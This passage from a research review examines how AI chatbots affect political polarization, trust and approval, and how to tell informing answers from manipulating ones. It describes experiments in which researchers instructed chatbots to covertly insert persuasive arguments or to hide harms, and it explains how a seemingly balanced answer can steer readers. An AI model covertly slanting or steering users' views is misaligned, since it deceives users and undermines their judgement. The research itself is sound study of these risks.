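A mismatch may therefore be more useful than a match. For instance, if a chatbot moved people against the result of a poll on how companies should design chatbots, someone should check whether it was favouring its developer. A match is only weak reassurance, especially when the polls narrowed the party gap and the chatbot did not.

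### Chatbots that argue against the user

A private conversation with an AI can narrow disagreement if researchers instruct the AI to narrow it. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) surveyed 811 Americans in December 2024 about US support for Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The experiment excluded people who already chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping the current level of support. Participants could then talk to one of two versions of GPT-4o for six minutes. One version had arguments for each side and instructions to persuade participants to choose 4. The other had instructions to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinion.

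People who talked to the persuasive version ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than those who talked to the validating one. In the persuasive group, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 points to 1.58, while the gap in the comparison group did not change. Most people in both groups gave the same answer as before. A month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, the effect on distance from the midpoint was still statistically significant.

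The validating chatbot is an odd comparison, because it could have pushed people away from the midpoint, making the persuasive one look better. This probably explains little of the result, since similar shares of both groups moved that way. But the experiment compares persuasion with validation, so it doesn't test the effect of balanced answers.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, suggests that the conversation itself adds little. Participants chatted with the AI, chatted with a person who could earn a dollar for changing someone's mind, or saw a plain list of the same arguments. How far they moved towards the middle did not differ significantly between the three groups, though the movement was significant in the AI and list groups and not in the group with human persuaders. There was no untreated group this time, so some of the movement could be regression to the mean, especially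 as the experiment excluded people who first chose the midpoint.

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, and GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. A control group talked to it about firefighters instead. Participants started about 4 points from the midpoint, out of a possible 5. Compared with the control group, arguing with the AI reduced that distance by roughly 0.3 points (d = 0.27 or 0.28). A blunt chatbot worked as well as one that acknowledged the user's view and asked questions. The effect was measured only straight after the conversation, and the first experiment on its own found no significant difference between the groups.

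Another trial varied which side the user argued for. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 469 people debate or discuss an issue with an AI. Some defended their own view while the AI argued back, and others argued against their own view while the AI defended it. Defending one's own view produced the larger immediate fall in affective polarization (d = 0.21) and the larger move towards the other side's position (d = 0.20). The researchers had expected playing devil's advocate to reduce affective polarization more, as some classroom research had suggested.

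This makes sense if hearing good counterarguments matters more than inventing them. Another 58 people wrote essays without an AI, and overall the AI conversations reduced affective polarization no more than the essays did. People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43), but the size of this difference is uncertain because so few people wrote essays. Support for democratic norms among those who defended their view against the AI also fell relative to the essay writers' (d = 0.35), so an intervention can improve one measure while worsening another.

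These results don't show the effect of a balanced answer, because the chatbots gave supporters and opponents different arguments. Suppose one good argument moves any reader half a point towards its conclusion, and opponents of the 20 mph limit start at an average of 3 and supporters at 7.

| What people hear | Opponents | Supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case against their own view | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
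| The case for 20 mph | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Both cases, equally strong | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The readers are equally persuadable in every row, but the gap narrows only when each side hears just the other's case. If readers show biased assimilation, hearing both cases could widen the gap.

Moving people towards the midpoint isn't always an improvement. Someone with an extreme view on a question of fact, such as whether slower cars injure fewer people, may be correct. On questions of value, the midpoint depends on how the researcher wrote the scale. Hruschka and Appel say that depolarization is not a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise opposed to democratic constitutions.

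Some chatbots make people's views less extreme without presenting the opposing case. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 people in which an AI asked users to give supporting arguments. People with extreme positions became more moderate, apparently because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. Only some of the effects lasted a month. These conversations were closer to ordinary ones than those with a chatbot instructed to persuade, but the experiments didn't test answers that present several views.

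### Warmer feelings without changed positions

Chatbots can also change how people feel about their opponents. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, people whose chatbot listened and acknowledged their view felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them than did the control group (d = 0.23) or people whose chatbot was blunt (d = 0.55). The chatbot's tone made no clear difference to people's positions. Walter's Ukraine chatbot moderated positions and increased people's reported understanding of their opponents, but did not make people feel warmer towards those opponents.

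Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite combination of results in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and state their position. GPT-4.1 then spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares the two surprising conditions with the most predictable one, in which a member of the participant's own party agreed. All figures are points on scales from 0 to 100.

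| | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −3.1 | −5.3 |
| Warmth towards own party | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Warmth towards other party | Small | +4.3 |
| Perceived gap between the parties on the issue | −4.6 | −9.6 |

Participants' own positions did not become measurably more or less extreme. The largest fall in affective polarization came from a chatbot that agreed with everything the user had said, so warmer feelings don't show that someone has considered the other side's arguments. When the chatbot presented itself as a member of the user's own party and disagreed with them, affective polarization fell mainly because people felt less warmly towards that party. At least four weeks later, nearly all of these effects had disappeared.

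An AI can also make people feel warmer towards political opponents by correcting their beliefs about them. In one of the five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats badly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. Participants then spent ten minutes with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. The Republican chatbot's answers showed less concern for the environment than real Republicans' answers (3.1 against 3.7 on a five-point scale), but were still closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses. Participants' estimates became more accurate, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100.

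Unlike that study, the next one had a control group, which chatted about cats and dogs. Democrats who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among Democrats in the control group. In another study, talking to a chatbot from the other side made people more willing to talk to a real opponent. Given a choice between talking to an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group.

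The warmth didn't last. When Lira Luttges and colleagues followed up a new sample of Democrats, the effect fell from a d of 0.46 immediately afterwards to 0.05 a week later, a remainder that could be chance. Changes in position may last longer than changes in feeling, since Walter's effect was still detectable after a month, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The lesson for multi-perspective answers is probably to describe each side accurately. If a driver believes that supporters of the 20 mph limit all hate cars, an answer that reports what most supporters think could correct that belief, while one that takes its views from the loudest campaigners could reinforce it. This is another reason to check an answer's validity (the share of its views that people really hold) as well as its coverage.

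### Whether chatbots create echo chambers

Early research raised the concern that people would use chatbots to find support for their existing views. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research universal healthcare, sanctuary cities or student debt, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

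For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, and 15 or 16 with the chatbot, depending on whether it cited its sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is about half a query per person.

Chatbot users' attitudes did not become more extreme, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of search engine users. But when everyone then read two new articles, chatbot users showed a stronger preference for the one they agreed with. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement with it 1.8 or 1.9 points higher than with the opposing article, compared with 0.8 points among search engine users. Sharma and colleagues counted this as polarization, and it could affect what people read next, but it isn't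 evidence that the two sides' positions moved apart. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot biased towards the user's view made their queries even more one-sided.

Later evidence is mixed. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found that chatbot and search engine users were about equally likely to keep their original attitude. *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries in which AI conversations were much less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. But people may ask chatbots about medical symptoms and argue about elections on social media, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the technology itself.

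In one of the 21 studies in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), 774 people read ChatGPT's reply to a slanted query, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query, with a d of about 0.5 for nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. Briefly mentioning the other side may therefore do little to correct the effect of a slanted question.

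When people searched Google for the health effects of caffeine, broader results made their final beliefs depend slightly less on their initial ones. Some used their own search terms, while others all searched for both benefits and risks. On average, two people who started 2 points apart would end up about 1.3 points apart after using their own terms and 1.1 after the broad search, so most of their initial difference remained after either search.

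In the study closest to testing a multi-perspective answer, Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask an AI chatbot about the effect of age on mental abilities. One version of the chatbot gave the most relevant answer, while the other gave a balanced answer of about the same length with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing (3.98 against 3.40) and rated it as equally useful. The published result compares only these averages, so it shows that breadth changed people's beliefs, but not whether people who started with opposite views ended up closer together.

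## Trust and approval

People can like an answer that doesn't change their minds. In a large survey of Americans, people on both sides of political questions approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that agreed with them. In other experiments, sceptical readers trusted a message more when it admitted drawbacks. Trust also affects persuasion. People resist an AI's arguments more after hearing that the AI favours the other party.

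### Approval, trust and trustworthiness

A driver who reads an AI's answer about the 20 mph limit may approve of it, meaning he thinks it is a good reply. He may also trust the AI, meaning he is willing to rely on its answers. Whether he is right to trust it depends on how accurate and complete those answers are. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, describe trust as something the audience does and trustworthiness as a property of the communicator. People can trust a source more or less than it deserves.

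A driver might approve of an answer because it is polite about drivers, even if it gets the journey times wrong. A survey can measure his approval and trust, but someone has to check the answer against the evidence to find out whether it deserves them.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed using approval to define neutrality. He argued that a neutral AI can sometimes change people's minds, because good evidence changes minds. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but it might then hide crucial facts or lie. Truthfulness alone doesn't make a model neutral, since a model can deceive people using only true facts.

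His alternative is maximum equal approval: a neutral answer is one that both sides approve of as much as possible and equally. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which Stray wrote with colleagues, gives a formal version. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Then:

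Maximum equal approval answer = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose a chatbot could answer the speed-limit question in three ways, and residents rate their approval of each from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Supporters of 20 mph | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for 20 mph | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

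The refusal has the smallest difference, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the balanced answer to it. The other two answers are on the frontier, since switching between them would please one side and displease the other. The balanced answer has the smaller difference of the two, so it wins.

The rule can give odd results when there are few answers to choose from. If one answer scored 0.80 and 0.60 and another scored 0.59 and 0.61, the rule would pick the second, which lowers one side's score by 0.21 and raises the other's by only 0.01. Choosing the answer that scores higher with its less satisfied side would avoid this. In the researchers' data, the two rules led to nearly the same choices.

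### Approval on 20 political issues

Stray and his colleagues tested the definition on 20 US issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They chose policy issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue they took 10 questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heavily loaded. AI models wrote eight answers to each question, or 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default replies of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length.

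The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains ratings from 7,434 Americans, who each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0.68 is therefore a little below "agree" (0.75), and doesn't mean that 68% of people approved.

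| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
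| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

On average, each side approved of the balanced answer only about 8% less than an answer that agreed with them. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2%, so people seem to recognize a fair answer even when they would prefer a favourable one. GPT's balanced answers scored 0.08 higher with the conservative side and 0.03 lower with the liberal side than its default replies did. Both sides approved of Grok's default replies almost equally, but those replies were on the frontier for only one issue in 20 because other answers usually pleased both sides more.

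Balance reduced approval more on some issues. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on its own side. On moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower. Because the two paragraphs were always the same length, the researchers concluded that these readers objected to the other side being included at all. But one paragraph can contain weaker arguments than the other, so some readers may have been objecting to a real imbalance.

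Others complained of false both-sidesism, or false balance. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Only 4% of balanced answers received very low ratings (an average of 0.25 or less across all the statements). An AI model sorted the comments on those answers and found this complaint in 10% of the comments, so it came from roughly one in 250 readers of balanced answers.

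In the same set of comments, 45% complained that the balanced answer was one-sided. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. So a developer can't treat every complaint of bias as evidence of bias. But a rare complaint can still be correct, especially on a factual question, where the few people who object to false balance may be the ones who know the evidence.

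### What approval leaves out

The PARETO study measured approval, not belief change or accuracy. Participants gave their positions before reading the answers but not afterwards, so the results can't show whether anyone learned something or changed their mind.

Approval correlated with trust in the AI and with willingness to use it again. The researchers see this as a sign that an AI with approval from both sides could become a widely trusted source. But people rated all three on one screen after reading a single short answer, so the correlation may partly reflect a general liking for that answer.

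Stray and his colleagues expect their definition to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth and that nobody has tested this expectation. The expectation seems reasonable for well-known falsehoods but weaker for errors that both sides accept. Suppose everyone in town assumes that the police will strictly enforce the 20 mph limit, which supporters welcome and opponents resent. An answer that repeats this assumption could win high and equal approval even if the police have said they have no officers available to enforce the limit.

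### Balanced chatbots and conspiracy beliefs

This problem is worse when one side's position contradicts strong evidence. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change and summarized the articles people chose. Four articles took the mainstream view, two described a secret agenda, and two objected to climate alarmism. Participants had to read at least four summaries.

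The researchers compared people with strong conspiracy beliefs with people who had weak ones, leaving out everyone in between. They expected the strong believers to trust the chatbot less, but found that they trusted it more.

| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | Strong conspiracy beliefs | Weak conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, conspiracies in general | 5.48 (84 people) | 4.39 (93 people) |
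| Study 2, climate conspiracies | 5.54 (23 people) | 4.54 (35 people) |

In the first study, the two groups didn't differ in how strongly they believed that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the conspiracy believers much. The second study fixed this by selecting people for their beliefs about climate conspiracies, but it had only 23 strong believers. The 95% confidence interval for its one-point difference in trust is roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points.

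Neither study compared its chatbot with a different one, so the results can't show that balance caused this trust. Conspiracy believers might have liked any news chatbot, or preferred one with no mainstream articles. Participants in the first study had also read beforehand that such chatbots present a balanced selection, which could have raised their ratings.

Dubey and colleagues hope that balanced chatbots can reach people inside information bubbles. In the first study, 55% of the articles that conspiracy believers chose were mainstream, close to the 57% in the other group. But conspiracy believers spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles and on one of the four other articles.

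Trust in the chatbot is beneficial if it leads someone to read and learn from a mainstream article they would otherwise avoid. But offering four headlines from each side could create false balance by suggesting that climate scientists are evenly divided. A reader who trusts the chatbot and comes to believe this is worse informed than before. People with weak conspiracy beliefs may therefore have been right to trust it less. The studies didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs about climate became more accurate, so they can't show whether the trust was beneficial.

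A chatbot could instead describe the fringe view accurately and explain why most scientists reject it. Nobody in these studies saw an answer like this, so it isn't clear how much of the conspiracy believers' trust the chatbot would keep.

### Sceptical readers and admitted drawbacks

Kerr and colleagues tested messages that do more to weigh the evidence. They wrote another version of a UK National Health Service text that encouraged people to get a COVID-19 vaccine and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The new version presented vaccination as a choice, said how well the vaccines worked and how common side effects were, stated what researchers didn't know, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In a second experiment, they did the same with the UK government's case for a new nuclear power plant. They called their versions balanced, but the versions are closer to weighted answers because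 they also described the quality of the evidence.

In the vaccine experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated adults trusted the balanced and persuasive versions about equally (5.39 and 5.28 out of 7). In the nuclear experiment, 1,034 adults trusted the balanced version more (4.92 against 4.70, d = 0.17).

These averages combine sceptics and enthusiasts, who responded differently. The table shows how much the balanced version changed trust in the information, in standard deviations, calculated from the researchers' statistical models.

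| Reader's earlier view of vaccines or nuclear power | Vaccines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| More negative than average (by one standard deviation) | +0.18 | +0.46 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| More positive than average (by one standard deviation) | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Sceptical readers also mentally argued less with the balanced version. But the most enthusiastic 14% of readers in the vaccine experiment trusted the persuasive version slightly more than the balanced one.

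Research on two-sided messages had found that admitting and answering objections can increase credibility. But Kerr and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiments can't show which change won over the sceptics. They also tested only messages in favour of vaccines and nuclear power. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, focused on admitting uncertainty. They predicted that this would reduce trust more among readers whose beliefs already match the evidence, which would fit the reaction of the vaccine enthusiasts.

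Leaving out drawbacks may also make people more sceptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccines. About a third said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical, and most of those thought key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who already distrusted the vaccines may have blamed the communication afterwards.

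People were not necessarily more persuaded by the sources they trusted more. Those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power trusted it less than others trusted the balanced one, but they supported the new plant more. The researchers didn't measure support beforehand, so the persuasive message may have raised it, the balanced one may have lowered it, or both. Vaccination intentions did not differ between the two versions. In the experiment with three chatbots, students similarly trusted the opposing chatbot least but changed their opinions most often after talking to it.

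### How a warning about bias weakens persuasion

To test whether an AI's reputation affects its influence, researchers need to change the reputation and keep the AI the same. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told GPT-4.1 to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence, and gave it three rounds of conversation to change each person's mind.

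Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The table shows how much their agreement with the mistaken belief decreased, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Screen | Fall in agreement | Loss of persuasive effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| General notice that AI may be biased | About 1.2 | None detected |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favour the other party's views | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
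| The same warning, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief completely, from 34% to 22%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were still engaged. The warning may have made them trust the AI less and also defend their political side.

An AI can lose influence because of what people have heard about it, even if its answers haven't changed. In one experiment, Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and saw a photo of Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, with Trump, while Republicans read that it leaned left and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat. Both groups then talked to the same model with the same instructions, and the warnings reduced its influence on both.

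This loss of influence isn't always good for users. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, so the warnings left people further from expert opinion. A politician who calls an AI partisan could make people resist its accurate corrections as well as its slanted claims. The general notice had no detectable effect, which suggests that a standard disclaimer about possible bias wouldn't protect users from a slanted answer.

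### What a reputation for balance could do

If a reputation for bias weakens an AI's influence, a reputation for balance should make any remaining slant more persuasive. Suppose a chatbot's answer on the speed limit looks balanced but gives slightly better arguments for 20 mph, and this raises support for 20 mph by 2 points out of 100 among readers who think the chatbot is neutral. If readers who think it is biased against them respond 28% less, their support rises by only 1.4 points.

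A good reputation could also bring in more readers. If 1,000 residents use the chatbot when they think it is neutral, but only 600 do when they think it is biased, the total shift falls from 2,000 points to about 860. The same slant would therefore have more than twice the influence when residents think the chatbot is neutral. Readers' approval wouldn't reveal the slant, because they may not notice which side has the better arguments.

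The experiment supports only part of this reasoning. It shows that warning people about a partisan bias makes an AI that is openly trying to persuade them less persuasive, but it doesn't show that praising an AI's balance would make it more persuasive than usual. Most participants who saw no information had no strong opinion about the political bias of AI, so they may already have been treating ChatGPT as roughly neutral. The experiment didn't test a small slant inside an otherwise balanced answer.

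Other evidence on trust and persuasion is mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who trusted an AI assistant's competence more were also persuaded more. But the researchers didn't assign people to trust it, so people may have rated it as more competent because they found its arguments convincing. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people reported less human-like trust in an AI they believed was Chinese, yet it persuaded them just as much. National origin may matter less than partisan bias when the AI's country has no obvious stake in the question.

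Hidden slant may also have less effect than the speed-limit example suggests. In a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion by an AI had little effect on people's political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Even so, a small shift per person could matter if a chatbot has millions of users.

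## How to tell an informing answer from a manipulating one

When a resident changes his mind about the 20 mph limit after reading an answer, the answer may have informed him or manipulated him. The size of the change doesn't show which, because an accurate account of the injury figures could move him ten points and a slanted one only two. The distinction depends on how the answer changed his mind, and philosophers disagree about which ways count as manipulation.

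### What philosophers mean by manipulation

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) starts from the idea that a manipulator gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion can do this too, so a definition of manipulation needs something more.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, add that the influence must be hidden, meaning that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions in this way by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. Giving someone reasons isn't manipulation, because it happens in the open, and neither is a nutrition label, which helps shoppers think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria may well be manipulation. They accept that the benefits sometimes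 justify the manipulation.

Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is always hidden. Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) that people usually call these tactics manipulative, even though they are obvious to the person on the receiving end. Susser and colleagues suspect that such manipulators are trying to hide what they are doing and failing. That explanation seems strained for nagging, which works only if the other person notices it.

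Another approach is to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. If this means skipping reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything qualifies. Even someone who exaggerates the advantages of a choice leaves the other person to think it over. A looser definition includes influence that undermines reasoning, for instance by giving people a distorted picture to reason from. This definition suits AI answers better, because someone may reason well from a slanted answer and still be misled.

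A third approach treats manipulation as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. The manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is unwarranted. By this definition, a campaigner manipulates parents if he frightens them with a danger he knows to be small, but not if he sincerely overestimates the danger.

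These accounts differ on two cases in which residents of different towns read the same chatbot answer about lowering the speed limit from 30 mph to 20 mph. In one town, a designer who wants to keep the 30 mph limit tells the chatbot to use only weak arguments for 20 mph. In the other, nobody gives that instruction, but the chatbot still uses only weak arguments for 20 mph because its training data contained more complaints from drivers than from parents.

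| Account | The designer weakens one side on purpose | The model does so without anyone intending it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Bypassing reasoning altogether | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Undermining reasoning | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Trickery | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

Intention matters for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't change what the residents believe. A developer can also form the intention later, by discovering the slant and deciding to keep it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play down their own makers' controversies, accepts that manipulation can happen whether or not the manufacturer intends it. For judging an answer, it is most useful to define manipulation without reference to intention, as influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement instead of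 giving them reasons.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, however, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A resident who carefully weighs a slanted set of arguments seems to fit that description. He makes his own decision but with worse information, and researchers can measure that harm by testing what he believes.

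### Why a balanced answer can still manipulate

It is tempting to think that a balanced answer can't manipulate anyone, because it takes no side. The argument has three premises.

1. An answer manipulates readers on a disputed question only if it pushes them towards one side.
2. An answer pushes readers towards a side only if it endorses that side.
3. A balanced answer endorses neither side.

A balanced answer to a disputed question could still manipulate readers, because its choice of arguments can push them towards one side even if it endorses neither.

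Suppose a resident thinks a 20 mph limit is as likely as not to cut serious injuries, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each side has a strong argument that should multiply the odds in its favour by 4 and a weak one that should multiply them by 1.5. An answer that gives both strong arguments leaves the resident at 50%. An answer that gives the weak argument for the limit and the strong one against it lowers the odds to 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375, a probability of 27%. Both answers give each side one argument and endorse neither side, and every sentence in them could be true.

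The first premise is doubtful too. Giving both sides equal space can make experts seem more divided than they are, which misleads readers without pushing them towards either side's conclusion. That may be enough for a manipulator, such as a council that wants to leave the limit at 30 and benefits if residents think nobody knows whether 20 would help.

A defender could reply that a balanced answer gives each side equally good arguments, so it doesn't push anyone toward a side. But then the definition no longer guarantees the third premise, and each answer has to be checked to see whether it pushes. The original argument seems convincing because "takes no side" can mean either that an answer endorses no view or that it favours no side in practice.

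Another defence is that some influence is unavoidable, since every answer has to put one side first. Noggle describes a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and who uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Crowding excuses the accidental bumps but not the shove. Similarly, a developer has to choose some order, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that best serves the developer's own side.

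### Whether any answer can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, the political centre is a position like any other, and staying out of a dispute tends to help the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. Models also pick up biases from their training data and from the people who rate their replies, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply by chance.

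The paper concludes that developers should approximate neutrality, and it describes eight ways to do it. For a single question, a model can refuse, offer a related fact without answering, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. Developers can also make a system treat every user alike, make it mirror each user's leanings, or publish its known biases. The last option is a market where people can choose between systems with different biases. Each option has a drawback. For example, refusing is fair but unhelpful, and presenting all the reasonable views can create false balance.

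Fisher and colleagues also tested some models of the time. GPT-4o set out several views on 99% of political opinion questions, which the researchers considered appropriate. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did so on 69% of questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o sorted the replies into types, and human reviewers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

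One of several replies to the claim that neutrality is impossible is to define neutrality more narrowly. Fisher and colleagues mention a version that rules out only defending a political principle on the grounds that one way of life is better than another. They accept that this version may be achievable for people who already value tolerance.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* offers a more practical reply. If possible answers range smoothly from those one side prefers to those the other prefers, its rule of maximum equal approval picks out exactly one level of approval, the same for both sides. Developers can aim for that level even if the political spectrum has no neutral centre. But equal approval is a different goal from favouring no view, so this reply avoids the philosophical claim without refuting it.

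People may also be able to use the idea of neutrality without a perfect definition. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used AI models to rate how neutral encyclopedia articles were. The models' instructions included a definition of neutrality that required an article to present significant views in proportion and not exaggerate fringe ones. When the researchers removed this definition, 86% of the ratings in a sample stayed exactly the same. The models seem to share a stable working idea of neutrality, although they could have learned it from the same sources, including Wikipedia.

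Fisher and colleagues are probably right about questions of value. Even an answer that sets two minutes of delay against a child's safety already treats the two as comparable. But an answer can be non-neutral without being manipulative, as when an AI openly favours a conclusion and gives accurate reasons for it.

### How far hidden steering moves people

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it in everyday life. After four weeks, they randomly chose some of these voters for eight weeks of covert persuasion. They instructed the chatbot to slip in a sentence or two against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs or money. The other voters used the same chatbot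 without this instruction, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) with the covert argument and 21 points (17 to 25) with the open conversation.

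One reason is that the chatbot seldom made the covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. The arguments were also short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

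Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would presumably risk losing more users.

These results don't show that a hidden slant is harmless when someone asks about the subject directly. A resident who asks about the speed limit has already raised the subject, which gives the chatbot a chance to slant its answer. A pilot experiment in the same paper comes closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to stress the benefits for mental health and not to volunteer the harms. For the others, it was told to give both sides roughly equal weight.

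People who used the slanted version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media, or about 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The difference had fallen to 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later and was close to zero by nine weeks. The slanted version also made people less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful, and more than half of that effect remained eight weeks later.

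This effect is about five times that of the covert arguments about basic income, although the topics differ too much for a precise comparison. The researchers had not registered the pilot in advance. It also had no group without special instructions, so part of the difference may come from the balanced version making people more critical of social media.

### Persuasion by piling up facts

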